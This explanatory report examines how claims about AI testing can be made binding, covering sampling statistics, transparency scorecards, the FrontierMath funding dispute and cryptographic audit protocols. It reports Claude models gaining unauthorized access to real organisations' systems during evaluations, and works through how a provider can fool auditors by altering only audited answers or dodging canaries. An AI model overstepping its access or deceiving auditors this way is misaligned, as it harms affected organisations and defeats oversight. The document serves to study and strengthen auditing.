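# Binding Commitments and Self-Reported Methods in Audits of AI Systems

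## What makes a claim about testing binding?

Companies that develop or deploy AI test their systems for dangerous abilities, errors and behaviour that users would object to. They describe this testing in blog posts, reports to regulators and the documents that accompany new models. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these descriptions, though few of them could check one. Other industries had the same problem with financial statements and aircraft, and dealt with it partly through independent audits and partly through law. Both are much less developed in AI.

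Suppose a developer sells a model that answers questions from the public. The developer announces that it reviewed a random 5% of 10,000 transcripts (saved conversations between the model and its users) and found no serious failure.

If every word of that is true, it is useful evidence. A random draw of 500 transcripts that turns up nothing supports, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the conclusion that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 contain a serious failure. With 60 in the pile, a random 500 would miss all of them less than one time in twenty. But the arithmetic only works if several other things hold, and a reader has to take each of them on trust:

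- That the 10,000 are all the transcripts. Statisticians call everything that a sample could have come from the population. A random sample carries no information about conversations that someone left out of the population, for instance because the logging system dropped them.
- That the draw was random and happened once. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a serious failure. A single random draw of 500 misses all 50 about 8% of the time. A developer that is willing to draw up to twenty times, stopping at the first clean sample, has about an 80% chance of getting one, and it can then say truthfully that the sample was random.
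- That the model in the transcripts is the one on sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how a system can change while the underlying model stays the same: the company edits the standing instructions, loosens a filter or connects a new tool, and the earlier test no longer describes the product.
- That the reviewers judged failures fairly. "Serious" has no fixed meaning. A reviewer on the developer's payroll might class a wrong drug dose as minor because the user never took the drug.
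- That a bad result would have come out. A developer that runs this review every month and publishes only the clean months makes no false statement in any of them.

A developer can get the population wrong without intending to mislead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. SecurityWeek reported that further analysis found no other case as severe. The July report gave an exact number of runs, but its readers could not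 have known that the population was incomplete.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

The developer's announcement is a methodology statement, a company's or auditor's own description of how it carried out a test, including the sample, model version, settings and exclusions. Such statements can contain small but important errors. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risks of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it amended the text to clarify that its red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to defeat a system) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic openly recorded the change in a changelog, but an outsider would have had little to check the original wording against.

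An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit is a check by an independent party of claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Some sources use "audit" more loosely. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) includes internal auditing among the possible forms of auditing, provided the company discloses at least some of the results. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), a study for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledges that companies can audit themselves but uses the word only for independent evaluations. The narrower usage is more helpful because the announcement about the 10,000 transcripts concerns an evaluation that the developer ran itself and no independent party has audited.

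Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Two auditors can both write "we found no problem" after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, an auditor spends perhaps a few weeks on one system, with ordinary API access to several versions of it and limited internal information. At level 2, the work takes months and extends to internal documents and staff interviews. Audits at these two levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Level 3 takes several years and includes access to the model's internals, and level 4 is continuous verification designed to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice in AI at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.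 As of January 2026, then, a developer could not have bought an audit that would prove its honesty to a determined sceptic.

### Three uses of the word "commitment"

Discussions of AI testing use "commitment" for things that have little in common, and a weak one can borrow credibility from a strong one.

A pledge is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it, such as "We will review a sample of transcripts every month." Governments and companies often call pledges "voluntary commitments", as the White House did with the promises on safety, security and trust that it obtained from AI companies in 2023.

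A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint of some data. The developer runs its file of 10,000 transcripts through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that yields the same one. The transcripts stay private, and the developer normally mixes in a secret random value so that outsiders can't test guesses about the contents. If an auditor later sees the file, the auditor can recompute the string and tell whether anyone has altered the file since publication. But the auditor can't tell from the string whether the file was complete when the developer made it, because a file with 2,000 conversations missing also produces a valid string.

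In game theory, a strategic commitment ties someone in advance to an action they might later prefer not to take. A general who burns the bridge behind the army so that it cannot retreat makes such a commitment. The developer in the example would like to see the result before deciding whether to publish. It gives up that choice if, before the review starts, it signs a contract that lets an outside reviewer publish whatever the review finds. Brundage and colleagues discussed a larger case in 2020, the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would bind themselves in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large future profits.

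### Detection and cost

A claim about testing is binding if, were it false, someone would probably find out and the claimant would then suffer a loss it could not avoid.

Let *G* be what a company gains from a false claim, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *C* the cost to the company if they do. The expected cost of lying is *p* × *C*, so in terms of profit alone, lying pays whenever *G* is greater than that. If the false claim about the transcripts wins $10 million of business and has a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $200 million for honesty to be more profitable. If either *p* or *C* is zero, the expected cost is zero, however large the other is.

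Detection must be *probable*, even though the formula might suggest that a huge penalty can make up for a tiny chance of detection. First, a company cannot lose more than it has, so *C* has a ceiling. Second, readers want to treat the absence of contradiction as evidence for the claim, which they cannot do if nobody could have contradicted it. The penalty must also be one the developer "cannot avoid", because a developer that promises only to "take appropriate action" if its statement proves wrong can set its own penalty.

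By this standard, the announcement about the 500 transcripts is not binding on any of the five points that a reader takes on trust, though it may well be true. A binding claim can also describe a poor test, since a developer could make a binding claim that it read 500 transcripts and still have chosen reviewers who would not recognise a failure.

There are three main ways to bind a claim, and each affects a different part of the calculation. The first is to design the test so that others can check it. The developer can publish the fingerprint of its transcripts, then pick the 500 using random numbers from a public source it can't predict or control. Anyone can then check which transcripts it should have read. This prevents repeated draws but doesn't show that the population is complete.

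Another is access rights, which let an outsider see the records, the systems or the staff. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, with the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Access raises the chance of detection, and a right to publish limits the company's ability to suppress embarrassing findings. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access and verification as separate capacities. The distinction matters because an auditor can read every transcript in a folder and still not know whether the folder holds all of them.

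The remaining way is outside enforcement, in which a customer, a regulator or a court imposes the penalty. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues gave the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as their example of a law that changes developers' incentives. It allows authorities to penalise companies that fail to protect personal data.

Most schemes that rely on only one of these do not make a claim binding. Suppose a former employee reveals that the developer had 14,000 transcripts and set 4,000 aside. If this has no contractual or legal consequences and customers don't react, the developer corrects its web page and carries on. International weapons bans have this weakness because no authority stands above the states that sign them. Brundage and colleagues cited Syria, where Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons to murder civilians. This was widely known and condemned but had, in their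 words, "minimal consequences from the international community".

In the opposite case, a statute sets ruinous fines for false statements about testing, but the fines are never imposed because no outsider can count the transcripts. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure describes a situation close to this. An organisation whose systems have been broken into can usually go to the police or the courts, but neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything before the company contacted them. If Anthropic had earlier assured the public that all its cybersecurity tests ran in sealed environments, the assurance would have been false, and the organisations with the strongest grounds for complaint would not have known they had been affected.

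### Origins in AI policy

The 2020 study by Brundage and colleagues brought this way of thinking into AI policy. It grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco with researchers from universities, AI companies and civil society groups. The organisers first planned to write about trust in AI development in general. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The study compared the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, technology and institutions behind aviation safety and pay little attention to a manufacturer's publicity. It narrowed its subject to verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments.

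Their ten recommendations covered institutions (third-party audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws), software (audit trails that record how a company built and ran a system) and hardware (secure chips, precise measurement of computing power). They also borrowed from safety engineering a format in which an explicit argument must connect each claim to its evidence. Of the sample claims they listed, an auditor could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified," but hardly a promise to act in line with society's interests. The announcement about the transcripts is precise enough to audit, but it lacks evidence that anyone outside the company can examine.

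The study was mostly about detection, but in a footnote Brundage and colleagues conceded that being able to verify claims would not be enough on its own, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

The NTIA's report of March 2024 gave more attention to consequences. It followed a request for public comment in April 2023 that drew more than 1,440 responses. Goodman described accountability as a chain: disclosures, documentation and access feed evaluations and audits, which in turn feed liability, regulation and market pressure. Companies were to face consequences for unacceptable risks and for "making unfounded claims", which is close to the idea of a binding claim. The report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, but allowed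 that the requirement might have to wait because there were too few competent auditors. The report was part of the Biden administration's programme, and by March 2026 the Trump administration had taken AI policy in a different direction, according to an update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024).

One objection from the public comments still applies, although the policy is no longer in force. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the same report, cites a warning from BSA, a software industry association, that companies forced to publish their internal assessments would make them less thorough and find fewer problems. The agency partly agreed, and relied on independent evaluators, with disclosure of each audit's scope and methodology, to supply what self-assessment could not. Penalties for false statements raise a similar problem,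 because a developer that is penalized for a false account of its testing but not for giving no account can protect itself by publishing less.

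## What do AI developers' own accounts of their testing reveal?

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies published most of their methodology statements without any law requiring them, and nobody penalised a company for what it left out. Several groups of researchers have since graded these statements item by item, and they broadly agree that companies describe what they tested and how well the model did but seldom explain who chose and paid the testers or which settings the model ran with.

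### What the reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25 papers on AI evaluation and listed six kinds of context that a reader needs to interpret a test result. They then graded 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on frontier models (the most capable of their time). A report received 0 for omitting an item, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

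| Kind of context | What a reader should learn | Average score (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which system, for what purpose, and when the result expires | 1.25 |
| Method | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and where to send corrections | 1.10 |
| Auditor identity | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
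| Access and resources | The testers' access to the model, their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected the testers, who paid them, and on what terms | 0.15 |

Of the 20 reports, 13 came from developers and seven from outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American governments' AI institutes. All seven outside reports scored zero for integrity because they did not explain how the evaluator got the job or what it had agreed to. Only three reports, all by developers, earned a point for integrity, and those mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human comparison scores. None of the 20 gave conditions that would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

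Google DeepMind wrote both the most thorough report in the sample, with an average of 1.44, and one of the four least thorough, with 0.56, so ability doesn't explain the gaps. Developers also weren't asked to disclose much more. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two for disclosures about access.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual project led from Stanford, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.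 Seven companies agreed to write a report for the index, down from 14 the year before.

Testing was one of the areas where companies disclosed a lot of results and little about how they got them:

- Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their model could do. Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, also released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them.
- None measured and published how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memory.
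- Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM's risk tests were repeatable.

Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between what companies disclose about capabilities and about risks to incentives. Good capability scores help sell the product, while disclosing a risk might help someone sue. IBM scored 95 overall and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, so no general obstacle prevents disclosure. IBM's customers are mostly businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product and may ask harder questions than consumers do.

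*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a finished report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues picked them because they were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met in part, and seven were not met by any report. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or a result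 that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Omissions like these can mislead readers even when every published number is right. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which looks like no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI broke no rule, but a reader who wanted to know whether o3 was more dangerous than o1 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

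### Missing settings

The same model can do much better or worse depending on whether the tester lets it reason at length before answering, whether it has tools, and how the prompt is worded. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,843 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers none. The figures come from records that 30 organisations contributed, so they could miss settings that appear only in a company's PDF, but such omissions would have to be very common to explain the developers' zero.

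Academic researchers, who have no product to sell, do little better. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of research literature and found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Of the papers whose full text they could check, 18.4% gave the test date. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. In the abstracts, which are all that many readers see, the figure was 2.2%.

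Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. In their invented example, a clinical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a bare prompt, no reasoning and no tools. The team's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper repeats the claim, and a doctor who reads the headline has no way to know how limited the test was.

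The missing dates made the audit itself harder. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to measure how far the models in each paper trailed the best model available on the day of the test, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Where a paper gave no test date, the two auditors had to estimate one. Across 12,668 papers the median gap was 10.45 points, which is more than the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its much later Claude Opus 4.5. In the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Perhaps authors who record dates also choose newer models, or perhaps the estimates are off. The papers don't contain enough information to tell.

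Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journal editors to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. Enforcement is the important part since, as Reuel and colleagues note, researchers have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists of this kind, partly because filling them in duplicates work.

### The White House pledges

A company's own account of its methods is often the only public evidence that it has kept a pledge. In July and September 2023, 15 AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and publicly reporting the models' capabilities and limitations. Apple made the same promises in July 2024.

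*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from their text, and scores all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

The promise to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them scored highest, at 92.2%. That score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models satisfied the indicators automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any promise. Protecting model weights came last, with eleven companies scoring zero and none getting full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only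 the lower figure is possible, because the average would be under 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two out of three.

Among the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. None showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology.

A company could score zero here without breaking its word, because only the promise about public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. The wording of the pledges also made scoring harder. Two researchers who had studied the pledge closely and read the same documents separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on whether the company had done what it promised in only 75.6% of cases.

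Scoring prompted some companies to publish more. The 2025 transparency index also covered the security of model weights, and eight of its 13 companies had disclosed their measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures companies made for the index, though the two groups of companies only partly overlap.

### What a high score proves

All of these rubrics award credit for what a developer states, whether or not it is true. The developer that said it had read a random 500 of its 10,000 transcripts could score well on any of these rubrics by also stating the model version, its reviewers' qualifications and its definition of a serious failure. It would get the same score if it had drawn twenty samples of 500 and reported only the one with the fewest failures.

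Staufer and colleagues graded how thoroughly a report described the work, not how good the work was. A report whose writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it, and justified that, would have earned full marks for review. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit even when its other conduct counted against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

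Grading companies on their disclosures may encourage false ones, since a company loses a point for saying nothing but not for saying something false. Before publishing the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft score and invited corrections. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points as companies clarified and added to their disclosures. Most of the additions were probably accurate, but an inaccurate one would have raised the score just as much.

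Staufer and colleagues reply that fraud is not unique to AI, that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure gives reviewers something to check. This is a good argument, because a statement has to be specific before it can be proved wrong. If a company writes that it "tested extensively for biological risks", no document or witness could contradict it. Once OpenAI had written that o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version of a named test, anyone with access to the test and the model could rerun it, and a reader could see why SecureBio's numbers differed. Specific statements make a false one more likely to be detected, but they don't change the consequences of being caught, which depend on contracts, customers and the laws against false statements.

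The reply also depends on somebody checking the results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in their collection had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Because so many settings go unreported, nobody can tell whether a given disagreement comes from misreporting or from a different prompt. A developer whose number looks too high can usually point to some setting it never mentioned, so a company that fears contradiction has a reason to leave the settings out.

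### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed confidentiality agreements. Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them. Journalists reported that Epoch kept the problems secret so that AI companies could not train on them.

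On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, which added a line thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

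*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath had never heard of OpenAI's involvement. It also reported a second-hand claim that the company had the problems and answers. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

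Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post and conceded most of its points. He wrote that Epoch's contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing its source of funding and OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, but it had not done so consistently and had not named the lab. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder because "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." To reassure readers about the score, he said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch had kept a holdout set of problems from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models independently.

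The second assurance was premature. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the holdout set and had not yet verified the 25% figure. He personally believed the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete."

OpenAI's side came mainly from individual employees. Some had publicly described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" test, which was strange because the company had the solutions. Nat McAleese, one of these employees, wrote on Twitter that the problems had not guided the company's work on o1 or o3. That claim is specific, and if it were false, a former employee could contradict it and cause lasting embarrassment. But nobody outside the company could check it.

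Epoch AI then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had required permission to name OpenAI publicly but had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

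Critics had two objections to the verbal agreement. One commenter on LessWrong told Epoch to get it in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written version would not be very reassuring either, because it would be hard to check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and developers sometimes train on material without noticing. The other objection was that the promise covered too little. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company can gain a lot from a set of hard problems without training on them, for instance by using them to decide which of several experimental versions to develop further.

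A holdout set addresses part of this, because a model that had absorbed the answers would do much worse on problems whose answers OpenAI lacked. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would score between about 14% and 38%, 95% of the time. The holdout set could therefore reveal a model whose true ability was near the old record of 2%, but not one that had gained a few points from its developer's access. OpenAI also had the 50 problem statements, so nothing physically stopped it from hiring mathematicians to solve them.

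When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test. The model's score matched only the lower bound of the results OpenAI had published in December, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal setup or more computing power per question. Epoch had also tested on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, added that the public version was "a different model tuned for chat/product use." The December figure, the best-known number about o3, may still be accurate, but it described a system that customers could not use. Outsiders learned this only after the public release four months later.

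The affair did OpenAI little harm. Epoch took most of the criticism, apologised, and promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work. OpenAI had already commissioned Epoch to write harder problems by the time Epoch published its clarification. The page for the current version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now has a permanent notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

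That page also records errors that no developer's methodology statement would have revealed. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It fixed 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Companies and researchers had been quoting scores on the faulty version for a year and a half. Very few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have noticed the errors, because only a handful of the problems are public.

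Epoch AI has since started a separate collection of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath*. Epoch accepts only problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check. A sponsor of that collection would have no answer key to own, and a company that claimed to have solved a problem would have to produce a solution that others could run through the checker.

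## How easily can a company pass an audit it should fail?

Epoch AI's own test of o3 produced a more convincing number than OpenAI's, but an outside test has that advantage only if the company treats the tester like any other user. Auditors often can't pass as ordinary users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify a company before an audit. A company that can recognise the auditor's questions can fix only the behaviour the auditor will see and leave the rest unchanged.

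### Meta's Ad Library

In 2018 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened the Ad Library, a database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. By 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of ads for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements, and they were using the library to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

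Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents for a December 2025 investigation, which Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carried in full. According to these documents, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often typed into Meta's ad library to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. The aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

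Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries and added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The deleted ads did disappear for users too. But the regulators' searches were useful only as a sample of all the ads Meta ran, and the clean-up made that sample unrepresentative. A regulator who found nothing under a popular search term could no longer infer much about scams that used other words.

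In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America cited the tactic in a class action that accuses Meta of misleading users about the safety of its platforms, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*.

### Two answers out of 400

Meta had to delete real ads, but a company that answers an auditor's questions through its own software can simply send the auditor a different answer from the one it would give a customer.

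Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and a regulator wants to know whether the model favours one group of applicants over another. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the model approves 76% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, the gap is 0.26. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since it ignores whether the applicants could repay. But it is easy to calculate, and researchers often use it as a standard example. Suppose the regulator sets a lenient limit of 0.25.

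The auditor sends the bank 400 applications, 200 from each group. If the bank answered honestly, it would approve 152 from group A and 100 from group B. The gap in approval rates would be 0.26, and the bank would fail because the limit is 0.25. Each extra approval reported in group B narrows the gap by 0.005, so two are enough to pass. The bank's model doesn't change, so its customers get the same decisions as before.

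Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general version. Let *d* be the true gap on the auditor's questions, *ε* the limit, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the number of questions from each group. Changing one answer in a group moves that group's rate by one divided by the group's size and leaves the other group's rate alone. No single change can therefore narrow the gap by more than 1/*n*min, where *n*min is the size of the smaller group. To close the excess, |*d*| − *ε*, the company must change at least

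*m* = (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*min

answers, rounded up. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from the smaller group, one changed answer would hide the same excess, and adding more applicants from the larger group would not make cheating any harder. Even a bank that exceeded the limit by 0.10 would need only 20 changes in the balanced audit.

### Questions the auditor can already answer

An auditor can try to catch false answers by planting canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows. It might submit an application through a bank's public website as an ordinary customer, then ask about the same application during the audit. If the bank gives a different answer, the auditor has caught it.

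If the bank changes *m* of *n* answers without knowing which questions are canaries, a given canary is among the changed ones with probability *m*/*n*. The bank may recognise some canaries and leave them alone, so let *q* be the chance that it fails to recognise one. Each canary then exposes the bank with probability *qm*/*n* and misses with probability 1 − *qm*/*n*. If the auditor plants *k* canaries, the chance that at least one exposes the bank is

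1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

For the bank that changed two answers out of 400, five canaries with *q* = 0.8 give a 2% chance of detection, and fifty give about 18%. An auditor that could collect hundreds of answers by posing as a customer could measure the gap without the bank's help, so canaries are most useful where anonymous testing is possible but slow or expensive.

A related approach compares the company's answers with the auditor's own data on the correct decisions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this approach and found that honest models got roughly 10% to 20% of the answers wrong, so an auditor can't treat one wrong answer as proof of cheating. The auditor has to set a threshold for the overall error rate, and a company can hide false answers among honest mistakes as long as its error rate stays below that threshold.

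They simulated this with US census data on employment and with photographs of celebrities. To choose which answers to falsify, they applied four standard techniques for making models fairer, but only to the auditor's questions. The simulated company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in most cases was the whole gap. Sending more questions, up to 5,000, didn't reliably help the auditor. The amount the company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases they plotted, a model that judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy, so good models seldom get it wrong and the auditor could set a strict threshold.

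Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also proved that the auditor's data must stay private, because a company that knows the data can always find answers that satisfy both the fairness test and the accuracy test. A well-known public dataset therefore gives an auditor no protection.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

All of these tricks are cheap because the company knows which questions count. In 2026 Godinot and colleagues proposed an audit, called R²esPIR, that takes this knowledge away. With the bank, it would work like this:

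1. The bank and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until both accept that it represents the bank's customers.
2. The bank runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to them, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, adds a few canaries, and fetches those answers by a method that prevents the bank from learning which ones it has read.
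4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers it fetched, and the bank passes or fails.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a way of getting one item from a database without its owner finding out which. In outline, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The encryption lets the bank do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The bank multiplies each encrypted number by the answer stored in that position and adds up the results. Every unwanted answer is multiplied by zero, so the decrypted total is the answer the auditor wanted. The version that Godinot and colleagues chose also lets the auditor verify that the bank used the table of answers it committed to in the second step.

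The method takes around a millisecond per retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. The bank also reveals no more than in an ordinary audit, because the auditor still sees only about 400 answers. This matters to companies that regard their models as trade secrets.

Cheating now costs more, for two reasons. The candidate set has 1,000 applicants from each group, so each changed answer narrows the gap by 0.001 instead of 0.005. The bank also can't know what the gap will be among the 400 that the auditor happens to pick, so a bank that wants to be safe has to overcorrect. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following margin below the limit is enough to pass with probability 1 − *δ*:

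√(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*min)

For a 95% chance of passing, *δ* is 0.05, and with 200 sampled applicants in each group the margin is about 0.21. The bank also has to remove the original excess of 0.01, for a total of 0.22, or about 220 changes among the 2,000 answers. Five canaries with *q* = 0.8 would expose that many changes about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

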